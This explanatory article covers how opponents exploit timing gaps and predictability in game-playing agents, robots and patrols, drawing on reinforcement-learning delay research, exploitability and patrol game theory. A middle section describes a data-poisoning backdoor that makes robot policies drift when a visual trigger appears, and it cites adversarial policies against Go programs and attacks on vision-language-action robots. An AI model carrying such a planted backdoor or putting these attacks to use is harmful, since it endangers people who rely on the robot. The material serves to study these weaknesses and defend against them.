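# How opponents exploit the timing of scripted and learned agents

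## What a timing gap is and how an opponent uses it

An autonomous agent is a program or robot that observes its surroundings, decides what to do and acts, without a person directing each step. Those surroundings can change while it does this. A timing gap is an interval in which an opponent can act but the agent cannot yet respond. Such gaps occur in games, robot patrols, robot control, web automation and trading, and they are easiest to see in fighting games.

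*Footsies* is a stripped-down fighting game for two players that runs at 60 frames a second. *FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) turns it into a test bed for learning programs and lists how long each attack lasts. One ordinary attack takes 3 frames to start, can hit during the next 3, and then needs 15 frames, or a quarter of a second, of recovery. If the attack misses, the fighter can do nothing during the recovery, and an opponent who has stayed just out of reach can step in and hit. Players call this whiff punishing. A PlayStation guide gives the general rule that a player cannot block, move or attack again until the recovery animation ends, so the opponent has until then to hit.

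An opponent doesn't need unusual speed for this. They only have to notice the miss, press the button and start the counter-attack within the 15 frames, and they need much less time if they expect the miss.

### Where the gaps sit in the cycle

Much research on learning agents uses software in which no timing gap can arise. *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments* (2018) divides reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) into four steps: acting, observing, choosing an action and learning. Most software libraries for reinforcement learning take the agent's action and return the new state immediately, so the environment doesn't change while the agent chooses its next action. A real environment keeps changing during all four steps, so an action that suited the old situation may be wrong by the time it takes effect.

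*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) compares a synchronous loop with a real-time one. In the synchronous loop, the environment waits for the agent to finish reasoning, applies the chosen action and moves to the next state. In the real-time loop, the environment moves on at a fixed interval whether or not the agent is ready. If no action has arrived, it applies a null action, so the agent does nothing that turn. The shorter the interval, the more turns a slow agent loses. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) uses nearly the same protocol and states that "thinking costs progress in the world". If the environment contains an opponent, the opponent can move during the lost turns.

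An agent's reaction delay, D, is the time from an observation to the first action that can depend on it. In FootsiesGym, an action is executed 8 frames after the agent chooses it, by default. The agent also observes only every fourth frame, so it can miss an event for up to 4 frames before the delay begins. The worst case is therefore 12 frames, or a fifth of a second. The designers added the delay deliberately. *At Human Speed* (2018) did the same for an agent in *Super Smash Bros. Melee*, a game fast enough to push human players to the limits of their reaction time.

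After an agent starts an action, there may be a commitment period during which it cannot revise that action. In the case of the missed punch, the fighter may see the counter-attack coming and still be unable to respond.

An agent also leaves a gap when it is looking elsewhere. The time between two visits to the same place, or two checks of the same thing, is an unwatched interval. A patrol robot leaves a door unguarded until it returns, and a web agent that has checked a page may not check it again before it clicks. An agent can be committed to an action and not watching at the same time, as when a robot arm carries out a finished plan without using its camera.

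### Scripted, learned, and acting without looking

A scripted agent follows rules or a sequence of actions that a programmer wrote. A learned agent, usually a neural network, gets its behaviour from training. Both have a policy, the rule for choosing the next action based on what the agent has observed.

A closed-loop agent uses the latest observation to choose each action, while an open-loop agent acts by the clock or by a finished plan. Both scripted and trained agents can be of either kind. A script can contain a closed-loop rule such as "if the opponent jumps, block". In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained open-loop policies for squads of units in the strategy game *StarCraft II*. The policies received only the time step and each unit's identity, so they could only play back a sequence of actions.

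Most learned agents, including many robot arms, sit somewhere in between. Many current robot policies look at the scene once, predict a sequence of future actions called an action chunk, carry out part of it and then look again. The number of actions they carry out before the next chunk takes over is the execution horizon, s. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading systems act open-loop in this way for as long as half a second to a second. During that time, a trained network behaves like a script, carrying out actions it generated a moment earlier.

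If computing a chunk takes d steps, the last of its s actions is based on an observation d + s − 1 steps old. At 20 actions a second, with s = 15 and no computing time, that observation is 0.7 seconds old. The faster conveyor belt in the robot tests in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) moved at 5 centimetres a second, so an object on it would travel 3.5 centimetres in that time.

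Li and colleagues found that looking again after every action can make a policy perform worse. One saved version of their policy did best at s = 5 and another at s = 15. The second barely moved during the first steps of each chunk, so if it replanned too soon, the scene had hardly changed and it predicted the same slow start again. Zeng and colleagues attribute the problem to missing memory. People who demonstrate a task for a robot rely on memory, for instance of how long they have already paused, while the policy that imitates them usually receives only the latest one or two frames. Carrying out a longer plan makes up for this. When they gave policies a long enough history, the advantage of long open-loop stretches disappeared and the policies that replanned most often did best. So the script-like stretch seems to be a consequence of current design rather than a necessary feature of learned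 agents.

A change during such a stretch does not always do more harm than one present from the start. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) ran ten robot policies through simulated tasks in three matched versions: with no change, with a change in place when the instruction began, and with the same change arriving while the robot was already moving. Every policy did worse when the world changed. But for physical changes, such as a moved target or a new obstacle, arriving mid-motion made no detectable difference compared with being there from the start (an estimated 0.6 percentage points worse, with a 95% interval from 2.2 worse to 0.9 better). Changes to what the robot saw, such as a shifted camera, reduced performance by 5.4 points less when they arrived mid-motion, apparently because the robot had already made progress. A fixed rule set the moment of each change, usually when the gripper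 came within 6 centimetres of the object, so the experiment is good evidence about accidental changes but much weaker evidence about an opponent who picks the worst moment.

### How much an opponent can take

Game theory has a measure for that worst case. Take a two-player zero-sum game, in which whatever one side wins the other loses. Write v(π, σ) for the average payoff to an agent with policy π when the opponent plays σ. The best response to π is the opponent's policy that makes this payoff as small as possible. The value of the game, v\*, is the most that an agent can guarantee itself on average if it plays optimally. Exploitability is the difference between the two:

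exploitability of π = v\* − (the minimum of v(π, σ) over all σ)

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) rates a pair of policies by averaging this difference over both players. For a single agent facing opponents, the difference alone is enough.

For example, if a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the value of the game is 0. An agent that always plays rock scores −1 against an opponent who always plays paper, so its exploitability is 0 − (−1) = 1, the largest possible. An agent that picks each move with probability 1/3 averages 0 whatever the opponent does, so its exploitability is 0. If an agent plays rock with probability 1/2 and the other two moves with probability 1/4 each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the time and loses a quarter of the time. The agent then averages −1/4, and its exploitability is 1/4.

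A fighter who always attacks on the same beat can be exploited much like a rock-paper-scissors player who always picks rock. McDonald and colleagues note that no single option in fighting games beats all others, so a player who commits to one is easy to exploit. But an agent that is hard to exploit may still be bad at exploiting others. Timbers and colleagues note that a player who chooses uniformly at random only breaks even on average against one who always picks rock, even though a child could beat that opponent.

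One can check every reply in rock-paper-scissors but not in a large game, where finding an exact best response requires a pass through the whole tree of possible play. Researchers usually freeze the agent instead and train an opponent against it. The frozen agent is then part of the environment, so the opponent faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem, and standard reinforcement learning can search for a strong reply. Because the trained opponent may fall short of the best one, the amount it wins is only a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, which may be much larger.

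Timbers and colleagues measured the shortfall in a version of two-player poker, using simple agents whose exact exploitability they could calculate. Their trained opponent found 98.9% of the exploitability of an agent that plays at random, but only 69% for one that always calls. An older method that uses hand-written poker knowledge found 64.6% for the random agent and 99.1% for the caller, so neither method is safe to trust alone.

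Their chess result is a stronger warning that a trained opponent's failure to find an exploit is weak evidence that none exists. The opponent learned to beat an early version of a chess agent, which had trained for 50,000 batches, but none of the versions from 100,000 batches on. The researchers think the opponent never won a game against these later versions and so had nothing to learn from. The finished agent still had weaknesses, since it could not beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5.

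Exploitability also covers weaknesses that have nothing to do with timing. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents that won more than 97% of games against KataGo, a Go program running at superhuman strength. Slow reactions cannot explain those losses, because Go is turn-based and the board does not change while a player thinks. A high win rate shows that an agent is exploitable, but an experiment has to change only the timing to show that timing is the reason.

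### What counts as reliable

A single clean hit proves little, and neither does a run of hits if every game starts the same way. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) tested an algorithm called the Brute on Atari games. The Brute stores the best sequence of actions it has found and mostly repeats it. In *Asterix* it scored 6,909 points, about twice the 3,501 scored by DQN, a learned agent. When the game was changed so that each step had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of using the new one, the Brute's score fell to 308 and DQN's only to 3,123.

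Ellis and colleagues found the same thing in combat. Their clock-only squads fought the scripted AI built into *StarCraft II* and learned a good policy on all but four of 14 maps with fixed starting positions. When teams and starting positions were random, the squads did not learn a good policy on any map. However, Machado and colleagues warn that methods like the Brute still do well with random starts if everything after the start is deterministic.

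So "reliably" has to mean that the opponent succeeds over many trials without choosing the agent's state. The opponent may wait for a gap or provoke one, but it may not reset the game to the one moment when a memorised trick works.

Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers (2026), in *For How Long Should We Be Punching?*, come close to this standard with the scripted fighters in *Street Fighter II*. They trained an agent that chose an action once a second and held it until the next choice. It won all 100 test games against the scripted character Ryu, across eight difficulty levels, with a 95% margin of 2.6 percentage points. An agent that decided fifteen times a second won 74. The trained agents tended to repeat the same few moves, and the scripts failed to counter them. The once-a-second agent did much worse against eleven characters it had not met in training, winning 70% of 20 games against one and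 15% or fewer against each of the others. The experiment does not show whether the repeated moves worked because of their timing.

### Four explanations

Researchers in four fields, who seldom cite one another, explain such weaknesses differently. Those who study real-time reinforcement learning blame old information, because the world changes while the agent computes. They recommend that the agent act on fresher observations or allow for the delay. Those who study security patrols blame predictability, since an opponent who can work out when the agent will look or move can plan around it, and they recommend randomness. Those who study adversarial opponents blame training that never included such an opponent, and they recommend adding one. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), for example, opponents trained against agents that were no longer learning beat most of them without performing the intended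 task. Computer-security researchers blame system rules that let someone change a condition after the agent checks it and before the agent relies on it, a flaw known as TOCTOU (time of check to time of use). They recommend closing that opening in the system itself.

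## The case that agents are exploited because they act on old information

Standard reinforcement learning treats an agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent chooses an action, and the current state and that action determine the probabilities of the next state. The model leaves no time between seeing the state and acting on it. Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, object that researchers often use MDPs as if the world stood still while the agent chooses. A robot's surroundings can change while it chooses an action, and a web page can change in the few seconds between an agent reading it and clicking on it.

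In *Wait a Second! How Delays Disrupt Optimal Policies*, Dumnich and Wolfe (2025) use a small game to show how old information can mislead an agent. A shooter and a target each stand on the left, in the centre or on the right. At every step the target stays put, moves left or moves right, with equal probability. The shooter has two guns. One kills the target, but only if both players are in the same place. The other takes away 75% of the target's health from the same place, 50% from one place away and 25% from two.

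Suppose both players are in the centre and the target has full health. A shooter with up-to-date information should use the first gun and win at once. If its information is one step old, the target has only a one-in-three chance of still being there, and the second gun is the better choice.

They also trained agents in a larger shooting game, with average message delays from zero to 1.6 seconds. The agent trained without delay relied heavily on a long-range attack that needed precise aim. It did best when messages were instant, but did worse than delay-trained agents when messages were late. Old information seems to do the most harm when an action has to be exact. The agent's average disadvantage was 631 points of reward when the attack needed near-perfect aim, and only 97 when a near miss also counted.

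### The queue of pending actions

*Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits Bertsekas (1987) with the exact method for handling a constant delay in actions, and Altman and Nain (1992) with the version for a constant delay in observations.

Write w(t) for the state of the world at step t and a(t) for the action that the agent chooses at that step. Suppose that observations arrive D steps late, so at step t the agent sees w(t − D). That is too little for a good decision, because D more actions have reached the world since then, and the present depends on what they were. But the agent chose those actions itself and can remember them. It can therefore base its decision on the old observation and the list of actions together:

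x(t) = [ w(t − D), a(t − D), a(t − D + 1), …, a(t − 1) ]

From x(t) the agent can work out the odds of each possible present state. It starts from w(t − D), applies the oldest action on the list to get the probabilities of the next state, then applies the second action to each of those possibilities, and continues until it reaches step t:

P( w(t) | x(t) ) = Σ p( w(t − D + 1) | w(t − D), a(t − D) ) × … × p( w(t) | w(t − 1), a(t − 1) )

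The sum covers every route the world could have taken in between. Observations older than w(t − D) would not improve the estimate, so x(t) is the state of an ordinary MDP with no delay. Standard methods apply to this MDP, and *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) notes that its best policy is also best for the delayed problem.

Delayed actions lead to the same list. The agent sees the current state, but its choice takes effect only after D earlier choices have been executed. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) describes the list as a queue. At each step the environment executes the oldest pending action, regardless of what the agent now decides, and the new choice joins the back. Ramstedt and Pal's own proposal, which gives the agent exactly one step to choose, is the case D = 1.

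The difficulty is that the queue multiplies the number of decision states. With |S| possible world states and |A| possible actions, the number grows from |S| to |S| × |A|^D, because each of the D places in the queue can hold any action. With 6 actions, there are 36 possible queues when D = 2, 1,296 when D = 4, and more than 60 million when D = 10.

Designers can make a variable delay constant by holding every action until the longest delay has passed, but this makes all the agent's reactions as slow as its slowest. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) does this to test older methods.

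### What the queue leaves out

This method works when the agent's own actions and chance account for everything that happens. An opponent also makes moves, and the queue does not contain them.

For example, a fighter may have last seen its opponent five paces away and have two steps forward in its queue. If the opponent stays still, the fighter will be three paces away when its next action takes effect. But the opponent can step forward, stand still or step back at each of those two steps, so the distance could be anything from one pace to five. In general, an opponent with |B| possible moves could have played any of |B|^D unseen sequences over a delay of D steps.

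The agent can still cope if the opponent never changes its policy. Suppose the opponent plays b with probability σ(b | w) in state w. The agent can average over those moves:

p_σ( w′ | w, a ) = Σ_b σ(b | w) × p( w′ | w, a, b )

The agent can then treat the opponent as part of the environment, and the calculation with the queue still works. This applies to a scripted character whose rules depend only on the current state. But the average is wrong once the opponent changes its policy, and an opponent who wants to win will do that if it helps. In Dumnich and Wolfe's small game, the first gun has a one-in-three chance of hitting only because the target moves at random. If the target knew about the delay, it could leave the centre every time, and the first gun would never hit.

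The queue can even help the opponent. The agent cannot take back the actions in it, so an opponent who can guess them knows the agent's next D moves. An agent that plays perfectly within the delay is still at a disadvantage, because it must choose without seeing the opponent's latest moves, much as both players do in rock-paper-scissors. If v\* in the exploitability formula is the value of the delayed game, this agent has an exploitability of zero, but it may still lose most of its matches to a faster opponent.

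Most research on delay involves no opponent, so this argument is inferred from the mathematics. *At Human Speed*, a 2018 paper on *Super Smash Bros. Melee*, reports an early test of the method against people.

### Predicting the present in a fighting game

The researchers put a queue between the agent and the game, so that every action arrived a fixed number of steps late, and let the agent see the queue. In principle this gave the agent everything the exact method needs, but it still played much worse. They trained agents for a day against the game's built-in opponent at its hardest setting, with delays of up to 250 milliseconds. Longer delays led to slower learning and lower final scores. Delays had much the same effect in six Atari games, with mixed results only in *Ms. Pac-Man*.

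They blame the number of possible queues and the game's abrupt changes. Each character can be in any of more than 300 animation states, such as jumping, crouching or being stunned, and the right action depends on which states the characters will be in when it arrives. A small error in position can also turn a hit into a miss.

Their remedy was a neural network that predicts the next state from a state and an action. The agent feeds in the state it sees and the oldest action in the queue. It then feeds in the predicted state with the next action, and repeats this until the queue is empty. It chooses its new action as if the last predicted state were the present. During training, the researchers compared each prediction with the state that actually followed.

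In matches between learned agents with a four-step delay, the agent that predicted all four steps clearly beat those that predicted two or none. Against the built-in opponent, prediction made the agent slightly worse. The researchers suggest that this opponent is so easy to exploit that an agent gains little from prediction and does better with a simpler network that trains faster.

They then matched their agents with Professor Pro, the top player in the UK and 41st in the world at the time. With a delay of 12 frames, or 200 milliseconds, the agent without prediction lost all six games, and the agent with prediction won three of eight. With a delay of 14 frames, a predicting agent won two of seven. With so few games, if the two 12-frame agents had been equally good, chance alone would have given all of their three wins to the predicting one about 15% of the time.

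More recent information also probably doesn't explain Professor Pro's win. The researchers chose 12 frames as the shortest reaction time plausible for a human and put the average person's at about 250 milliseconds, so he was probably working from information at least as old as the agent's.

He could anticipate the other player, but the agent's model could not. The researchers write that their predictive model "ignores the opponent" and in effect treats the opponent as part of the environment. They propose a model that takes both players' actions into account, but they had not built one. Prediction also takes time. At a delay of 18 frames, the agent had to predict so many steps that it could no longer keep up with the game.

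*Finding the Time to Think* uses a related idea for agents that plan ahead. While the planner spends k frames choosing a move, a fast reflex policy supplies the k − 1 actions before that move. The planner simulates those actions, so it plans for the state in which its move will take effect. The researchers tested this in real-time *Pac-Man*, *Tetris* and *Snake*, where nothing adapts to the agent.

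### How old a robot's information becomes

Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, which are large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models usually take longer to run than the gap between movement commands. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the example of π0, a 3-billion-parameter model that is meant to supply an action every 20 milliseconds. On a fast graphics card, it needs 46 milliseconds to process its inputs before it generates any action. OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters, takes 321 milliseconds even in a version that its developers optimised for speed.

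Action chunks give the robot something to do in the meantime. In the simplest arrangement, called synchronous inference, the robot carries out part of a chunk, stops, looks and computes the next one. This produces visible pauses. With asynchronous inference the robot keeps moving while it computes. If computing is the only source of delay, D is the number of control steps that it takes, and the cycle runs as follows:

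1. At step 0 the robot takes a camera image and starts to compute a chunk of H actions, one for each step from 0 to H − 1. It carries on with the previous chunk while it waits.
2. The new chunk is ready at step D. Its first D actions were meant for steps that have already passed, so the robot discards them.
3. The robot carries out the next s actions, which are those for steps D to D + s − 1.
4. At step s it takes a new image and starts on another chunk, which is ready at step D + s, just as the current stretch ends.

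The chunk must cover both the wait, D, and the stretch that follows, s, so its length H must be at least D + s. *Pixel* (2026) describes a mobile robot that works this way and discards the actions whose time passed while it was computing.

The robot's information is D steps old at the start of each stretch and D + s − 1 steps old by the end. If D = 3, s = 10 and the robot takes 20 actions a second, each step lasts 0.05 seconds. The age of the observation then rises from 3 steps, or 0.15 seconds, to 12 steps, or 0.6 seconds. When the next chunk takes over, the age drops back to 0.15 seconds.

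The robot can take slightly longer than that to respond to an event. If something happens just after the image at step 0, the robot does not see it until step 10 and cannot act on it until step 13, almost 0.65 seconds later. If it happens just before an image, the delay is about 0.15 seconds. The average delay for an event at a random moment is 0.4 seconds. An opponent who knew when the camera image was due could therefore gain up to half a second by choosing when to move.

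Those numbers are invented, but real set-ups come close. Liu and Thapa Magar (2026), in *When Delay Meets Drift*, ran the model π0.5 in simulation at 20 actions a second, with a new image every 10 actions. Even with no computing delay, the model acted on images up to 450 milliseconds old, and any delay added to that. On a consumer graphics card it took 221 milliseconds to compute a chunk, so it would be acting on images up to about two-thirds of a second old.

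An agent can act often and still be acting on old information. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that acts 50 times a second on information that is always at least 100 milliseconds old. Simpler feedback and safety checks can keep running during a chunk of actions, so the robot may still stop when it bumps into something, even though it cannot yet change its plan.

A shorter execution horizon would let the robot observe its surroundings more often. But successive chunks may be inconsistent, and *React When You Need To* (2026) warns that switching between them frequently can make the movement unstable.

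### How much of the damage comes from old information

Delay greatly reduces success in Kinetix, a simulator of fast physical tasks such as throwing, catching and balancing. *Action ControlNet* (Guo and Guo, 2026) tested robot policies that switched directly from one chunk of actions to the next. Their success rate fell from 89% with no delay to 46% with a delay of four steps. *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found almost the same drop, from 91.5% to 49%. Delay did less harm in Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated manipulation tasks, where *Action ControlNet* found that a delay of fifteen steps reduced success from 80% to 70%.

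Part of the drop in Kinetix comes from the switch between chunks rather than from old information. The old chunk may be moving the arm above an obstacle when the new one, computed separately, sends it below. The arm then jerks suddenly, in a way unlike anything in the policy's training. Black and colleagues reduce this by fixing the actions that the robot is certain to carry out while it computes the new chunk, and making the rest of that chunk fit them.

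Their method raised success at a four-step delay from 46% to 61% in Guo and Guo's tests, even though the camera image was just as old as before. Yu and colleagues reached 68.3% with a different way of matching chunks. Based on these figures, between a third and a half of the loss came from badly joined movements, which better matching can repair without newer information.

How much a delay matters depends on the situation. Liu and Thapa Magar counted how often a robot arm in simulated tabletop tasks knocked an unrelated object more than 2 centimetres or pressed too hard on something. With the camera in its usual place, a delay of 400 milliseconds raised the rate of these violations from 4.5% to 8%. With the camera rotated by 60 degrees, the same delay raised it from 21.5% to 58.5%. Together, the delay and the rotation raised the rate by 33.5 percentage points more than the sum of their separate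 effects.

The proposed explanation is that each problem uses up some of the robot's margin for error, and harm follows only when the margin runs out. If that is right, an opponent who both disturbs what the robot sees and exploits its delay might do far more damage than by doing either alone. The experiment did not test this because it had no opponent, and it covered only one policy and one set of tasks.

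### Why errors grow during a chunk

Many robot policies express each action as a small change in position. If the robot's hand is at position p(t) and the action is u(t), its next position is p(t + 1) = p(t) + u(t). Now suppose that each action is slightly wrong, by an amount e(i). After K actions without a correction, the hand is out of place by the sum of all the errors:

total error = e(0) + e(1) + … + e(K − 1)

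An error of 1 millimetre per action, always in the same direction, adds up to 5 centimetres over a chunk of 50 actions. A robot that looks again after every action can correct the first millimetre before it adds many more. If the errors were random and independent, most of them would cancel out, and the typical total after 50 actions would be about 7 millimetres, because it grows with the square root of the number of actions. The errors also would not add up this way if each action named a fixed position to go to instead of a change from the current one.

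An attacker can make the errors all point the same way. In *SILENT DRIFT*, Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) did this by altering about 2% of the demonstrations used to train a robot policy. The trained policy behaved normally until a small coloured mark appeared in its view, then gradually drifted off target. In the LIBERO simulator, one such policy succeeded in 95.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 96.6% for a policy trained on unaltered demonstrations. When the mark appeared, its success rate fell by about 93%.

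The attack became stronger as chunks grew longer, then levelled off. But even when the policy took a new observation after every action, the mark reduced its success by 56%. So acting without new observations accounts for only part of the damage, and the rest comes from errors the network has learned to make.

This kind of attack is a backdoor, a hidden fault that someone plants during training and triggers later. The fault does more harm when the robot acts for a long time without new observations, but this doesn't show that a person in the room, with no access to the training data, could beat the robot by choosing when to move.

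### Robots that play against people

There seems to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 in which a live opponent learns the timing of a chunked robot policy and plans its moves around it. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on such robots and classes those that exploit action chunks as attacks on training. The attacks it covers on robots that are already trained include misleading patches in the camera's view, harmful instructions and tricks that make the robot freeze. Yu and colleagues tested robots on tasks with a conveyor belt, a moving button and a game of whack-a-mole, but a moving target is a much weaker test than an opponent who is trying to win.

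Table tennis research does include live physical opponents. *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (2026) reports that the ball is often in the air for less than a quarter of a second between shots. Some of this work is about keeping a rally going. The humanoid robot in *HITTER* (2025) managed 106 consecutive shots with a person and could return smashes 0.42 seconds after the opponent hit the ball.

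*Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024) is more useful here, because the researchers asked people after each game what strategies they had used against the robot. The players had found that it was weak against underspin, and only a few mentioned the speed of the ball. Those who mentioned underspin were more likely to have won, and measurements confirmed the weakness: the robot returned only half of the balls with some underspin and none with a lot.

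Sony's robot Ace has since played competitive matches under standard rules. According to SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros*, it won seven of 13 games against elite players in April 2025 but one of seven against professionals. In December 2025, an improved version beat three of four new opponents and lost to one professional. Onmanorama's *Robot ‘Ace’ outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026) adds that Sony claims further wins over professionals in March 2026.

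In Jacobs's *Sony AI builds a table tennis robot that reacts faster than humans*, project leader Peter Dürr describes the reaction time of the robot, Ace, as superhuman. He also says that professionals are very good at adapting to an opponent and finding weaknesses. Rui Takenaka, an elite player who has both beaten Ace and lost to it, noticed that its returns of simple serves were easier to attack. That weakness is in how the robot chooses its shots, and faster reactions would not necessarily fix it.

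SlashGear reports that people won most of their points against Ace with fast topspin shots, which leave a robot less time to respond. This fits equally well with Ace acting on old information and with Ace having current information but an arm too slow to reach the ball. To tell the two apart, someone would have to add a delay to the same robot and have it play the same opponents again.

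## The case that agents are exploited because they are predictable

In Dumnich and Wolfe's shooting game, old information misleads the shooter only because the target moves at random. If the target always stood still, a shooter with a one-step delay could use the precise gun every time and win. Game theorists apply the same reasoning to the player under attack, arguing that an opponent can exploit a timing gap only if they can predict what the agent will do during it. An agent that cannot shorten the gap should therefore make itself harder to predict.

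In *The Problem of Aiming and Evasion*, Isaacs considers a gunner whose shell takes time to reach a moving target. He writes that any fixed plan for the target is "a ruinous policy" once the gunner learns it. He recommends a mixed strategy, in which the target makes each decision at random, with carefully chosen probabilities.

Correcting for delay gives an agent no reason to randomize its actions. Adding the queue of pending actions to the state turns a delayed problem into an ordinary MDP, and an MDP with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that uses no randomness. Such a policy does as well as any other in an environment that doesn't adapt, but an opponent who learns it can predict what the agent will do in any situation.

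### A guard and an intruder

Suppose a guard checks a door every P = 10 minutes, and an intruder needs L = 5 undisturbed minutes to break in. An intruder who knows the schedule starts as soon as the guard leaves and always succeeds. One who arrives at a random moment succeeds only if that moment falls in the first 5 minutes after a check, so their chance is 1 − L/P, or 50%.

Now suppose the guard comes at random, still once every 10 minutes on average. At any moment, the chance of a visit in the next second is the same, however long ago the last one was. Mathematicians call this memoryless timing, or a Poisson process. To find the intruder's chance, divide the 5 minutes into n short stretches. The guard arrives in each stretch with probability L/(nP), so the intruder gets through all of them with probability (1 − L/(nP))^n. As the stretches get shorter, this approaches

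P(intruder succeeds) = exp(−L/P) = exp(−0.5) ≈ 61%

An intruder who has watched the door for a week does no better than one who has just arrived, because past visits don't help predict the next one.

Randomising therefore lowers the informed intruder's chance from 100% to 61%, but raises the uninformed intruder's from 50% to 61%. The guard makes as many visits as before, but some now come close together and leave longer gaps elsewhere. An intruder who arrives at a random moment has 10 minutes on average before the next visit, compared with 5 under the fixed schedule.

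A guard who knows L can do better by tossing a coin every 5 minutes and checking the door only on heads, which still makes one visit every 10 minutes on average. Any break-in of 5 minutes includes one toss, so an intruder succeeds half the time, however long the intruder has watched. No other schedule with the same number of visits gives a better guarantee, because a guard who makes half a visit per 5 minutes on average can't catch more than half of the intruders who arrive at random moments.

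If the guard's payoff is the chance of catching the intruder, the value of this game is therefore 0.5. The fixed schedule never catches an informed intruder, so its exploitability is 0.5. Memoryless visits catch 39% of intruders, so their exploitability is about 0.11, and the coin's exploitability is 0.

The coin works only if the guard is right about L. An intruder who needs 4 minutes can start right after a toss, finish before the next and succeed every time. The same intruder would succeed 67% of the time against memoryless visits. So memoryless timing is a sensible choice for a guard who doesn't know how fast the intruder is.

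### Robots that have to travel

A patrol robot takes time to travel between places, so even if it chooses its route at random, an intruder who can see it knows which places it cannot reach soon. In *Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling*, Agmon, Kaminka and Kraus (2014) work out how robots should randomise their movements under this constraint.

One example is a team of four robots that circle a 100-metre fence at 1 metre a second. If the robots spread out evenly and never turn round, one of them passes each point every 25 seconds. No other patrol visits the least-visited point more often. But an intruder who needs 20 seconds to get through can start just after a robot passes and finish 5 seconds before the next one arrives.

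Their remedy is for the robots to turn round at random from time to time. They divide the fence into segments that a robot crosses in one time step, and describe the patrol with four quantities:

- The spacing, d, is the number of segments from one robot to the next.
- The turning time, τ, is the number of steps that a robot needs to turn round.
- The penetration time, t, is the number of steps that the intruder must spend in one segment. It corresponds to L in the guard example.
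- The probability p is the chance that the robots go straight on at any step. Otherwise they turn round.

All the robots make the same choice at each step, which keeps them evenly spaced. If each decided for itself, the gap between two neighbours could widen to d + 2 segments. The intruder knows p and can see where the robots are, but cannot predict their random choices.

The probability of penetration detection for each segment is the chance that a robot passes through it during the intruder's t steps. The intruder picks the segment where this chance is lowest, so the robots choose p to make the lowest chance as high as possible.

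This helps only against intruders of medium speed. If t is at least d, robots that never turn reach every segment in time. If t is less than (d + τ)/2, at least one segment is too far from the robots on both sides, and the intruder can always get in there. On the 100-metre fence, with a one-second turn, the fixed patrol catches anyone who needs 25 seconds or more, but no patrol of this kind can stop an informed intruder who needs less than 13 seconds.

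A case with d = 4, t = 3 and τ = 1 is small enough to work out by hand. Take two neighbouring robots that are both facing clockwise, and number the segments between them from 1, just in front of the rear robot, to 4, just behind the front one. A robot can reach each segment within three steps in the following ways:

- **Segment 1:** The rear robot crosses it at once, with probability p, or turns round twice and then crosses it, with probability (1 − p)²p.
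- **Segment 2:** The rear robot goes straight on twice, with probability p².
- **Segment 3:** The rear robot goes straight on three times, with probability p³, or the front robot turns and comes back across two segments, with probability (1 − p)p². Together these make p².
- **Segment 4:** The rear robot is too far away. The front robot has to turn and come straight back, with probability (1 − p)p.

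| Segment | Chance of detection | Robots never turn (p = 1) | Robots turn half the time (p = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p + (1 − p)²p | 100% | 62.5% |
| 2 | p² | 100% | 25% |
| 3 | p² | 100% | 25% |
| 4 | (1 − p)p | 0% | 25% |

Segment 1 is never the weakest, so the guarantee is the smaller of p² and (1 − p)p. Both equal 1/4 at p = 1/2, and the second is never larger than that, so p = 1/2 is the best choice. The robots then catch even a fully informed intruder a quarter of the time, whereas the fixed patrol never does.

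Randomizing the patrol has a larger downside than in the guard example. An intruder who picks one of the four segments at random gets past the fixed patrol 25% of the time, but past the random one about 66% of the time. The benefit is that the informed intruder's chance of getting past falls from 100% to 75%.

For larger cases, Agmon and colleagues use a Markov chain, a model that tracks the probability of each position and direction from one step to the next. The chain gives each segment's detection probability as a curve that depends on p. The best p is either where two of these curves cross or at the peak of the lowest one.

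With 16 segments between robots, the best p was above 0.8 for every penetration time from 9 to 15 steps, so the robots should mostly keep going. The guarantee improved as the intruder's penetration time rose from about half the spacing to nearly all of it.

They also considered robots on rails, which can move either way without turning. With d = 16 and t = 12, such a robot should go one way with probability 0.707 and the other with probability 0.293. If it chose each direction with equal probability, it would tend to stay near its starting point and neglect the segments halfway to its neighbour.

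These patrols are proven to be the best only for robots that make each choice without regard to their earlier ones. Agmon and colleagues leave open whether a longer memory would help. They also describe simulations by Sak, Wainer and Goldenstein, who tested several random patrols on more complicated maps. Which patrol did best depended on the map's layout.

### FlipIt and the value of seeing the last move

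The intruder in the patrol problem has to finish before the next visit, whereas the attacker in *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) has already got in and is thrown out by the defender's next move. Two players compete for a resource such as a password or a server. Either can take it at any time by making a move, and keeps it until the other moves. With a password, the attacker moves by stealing it and the defender by resetting it.

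Neither player sees the other's moves as they happen. A player finds out who was in control only by making a move, and each move has a cost. Over a long game, a player's score is

benefit = share of time in control − (cost of a move × moves per unit of time)

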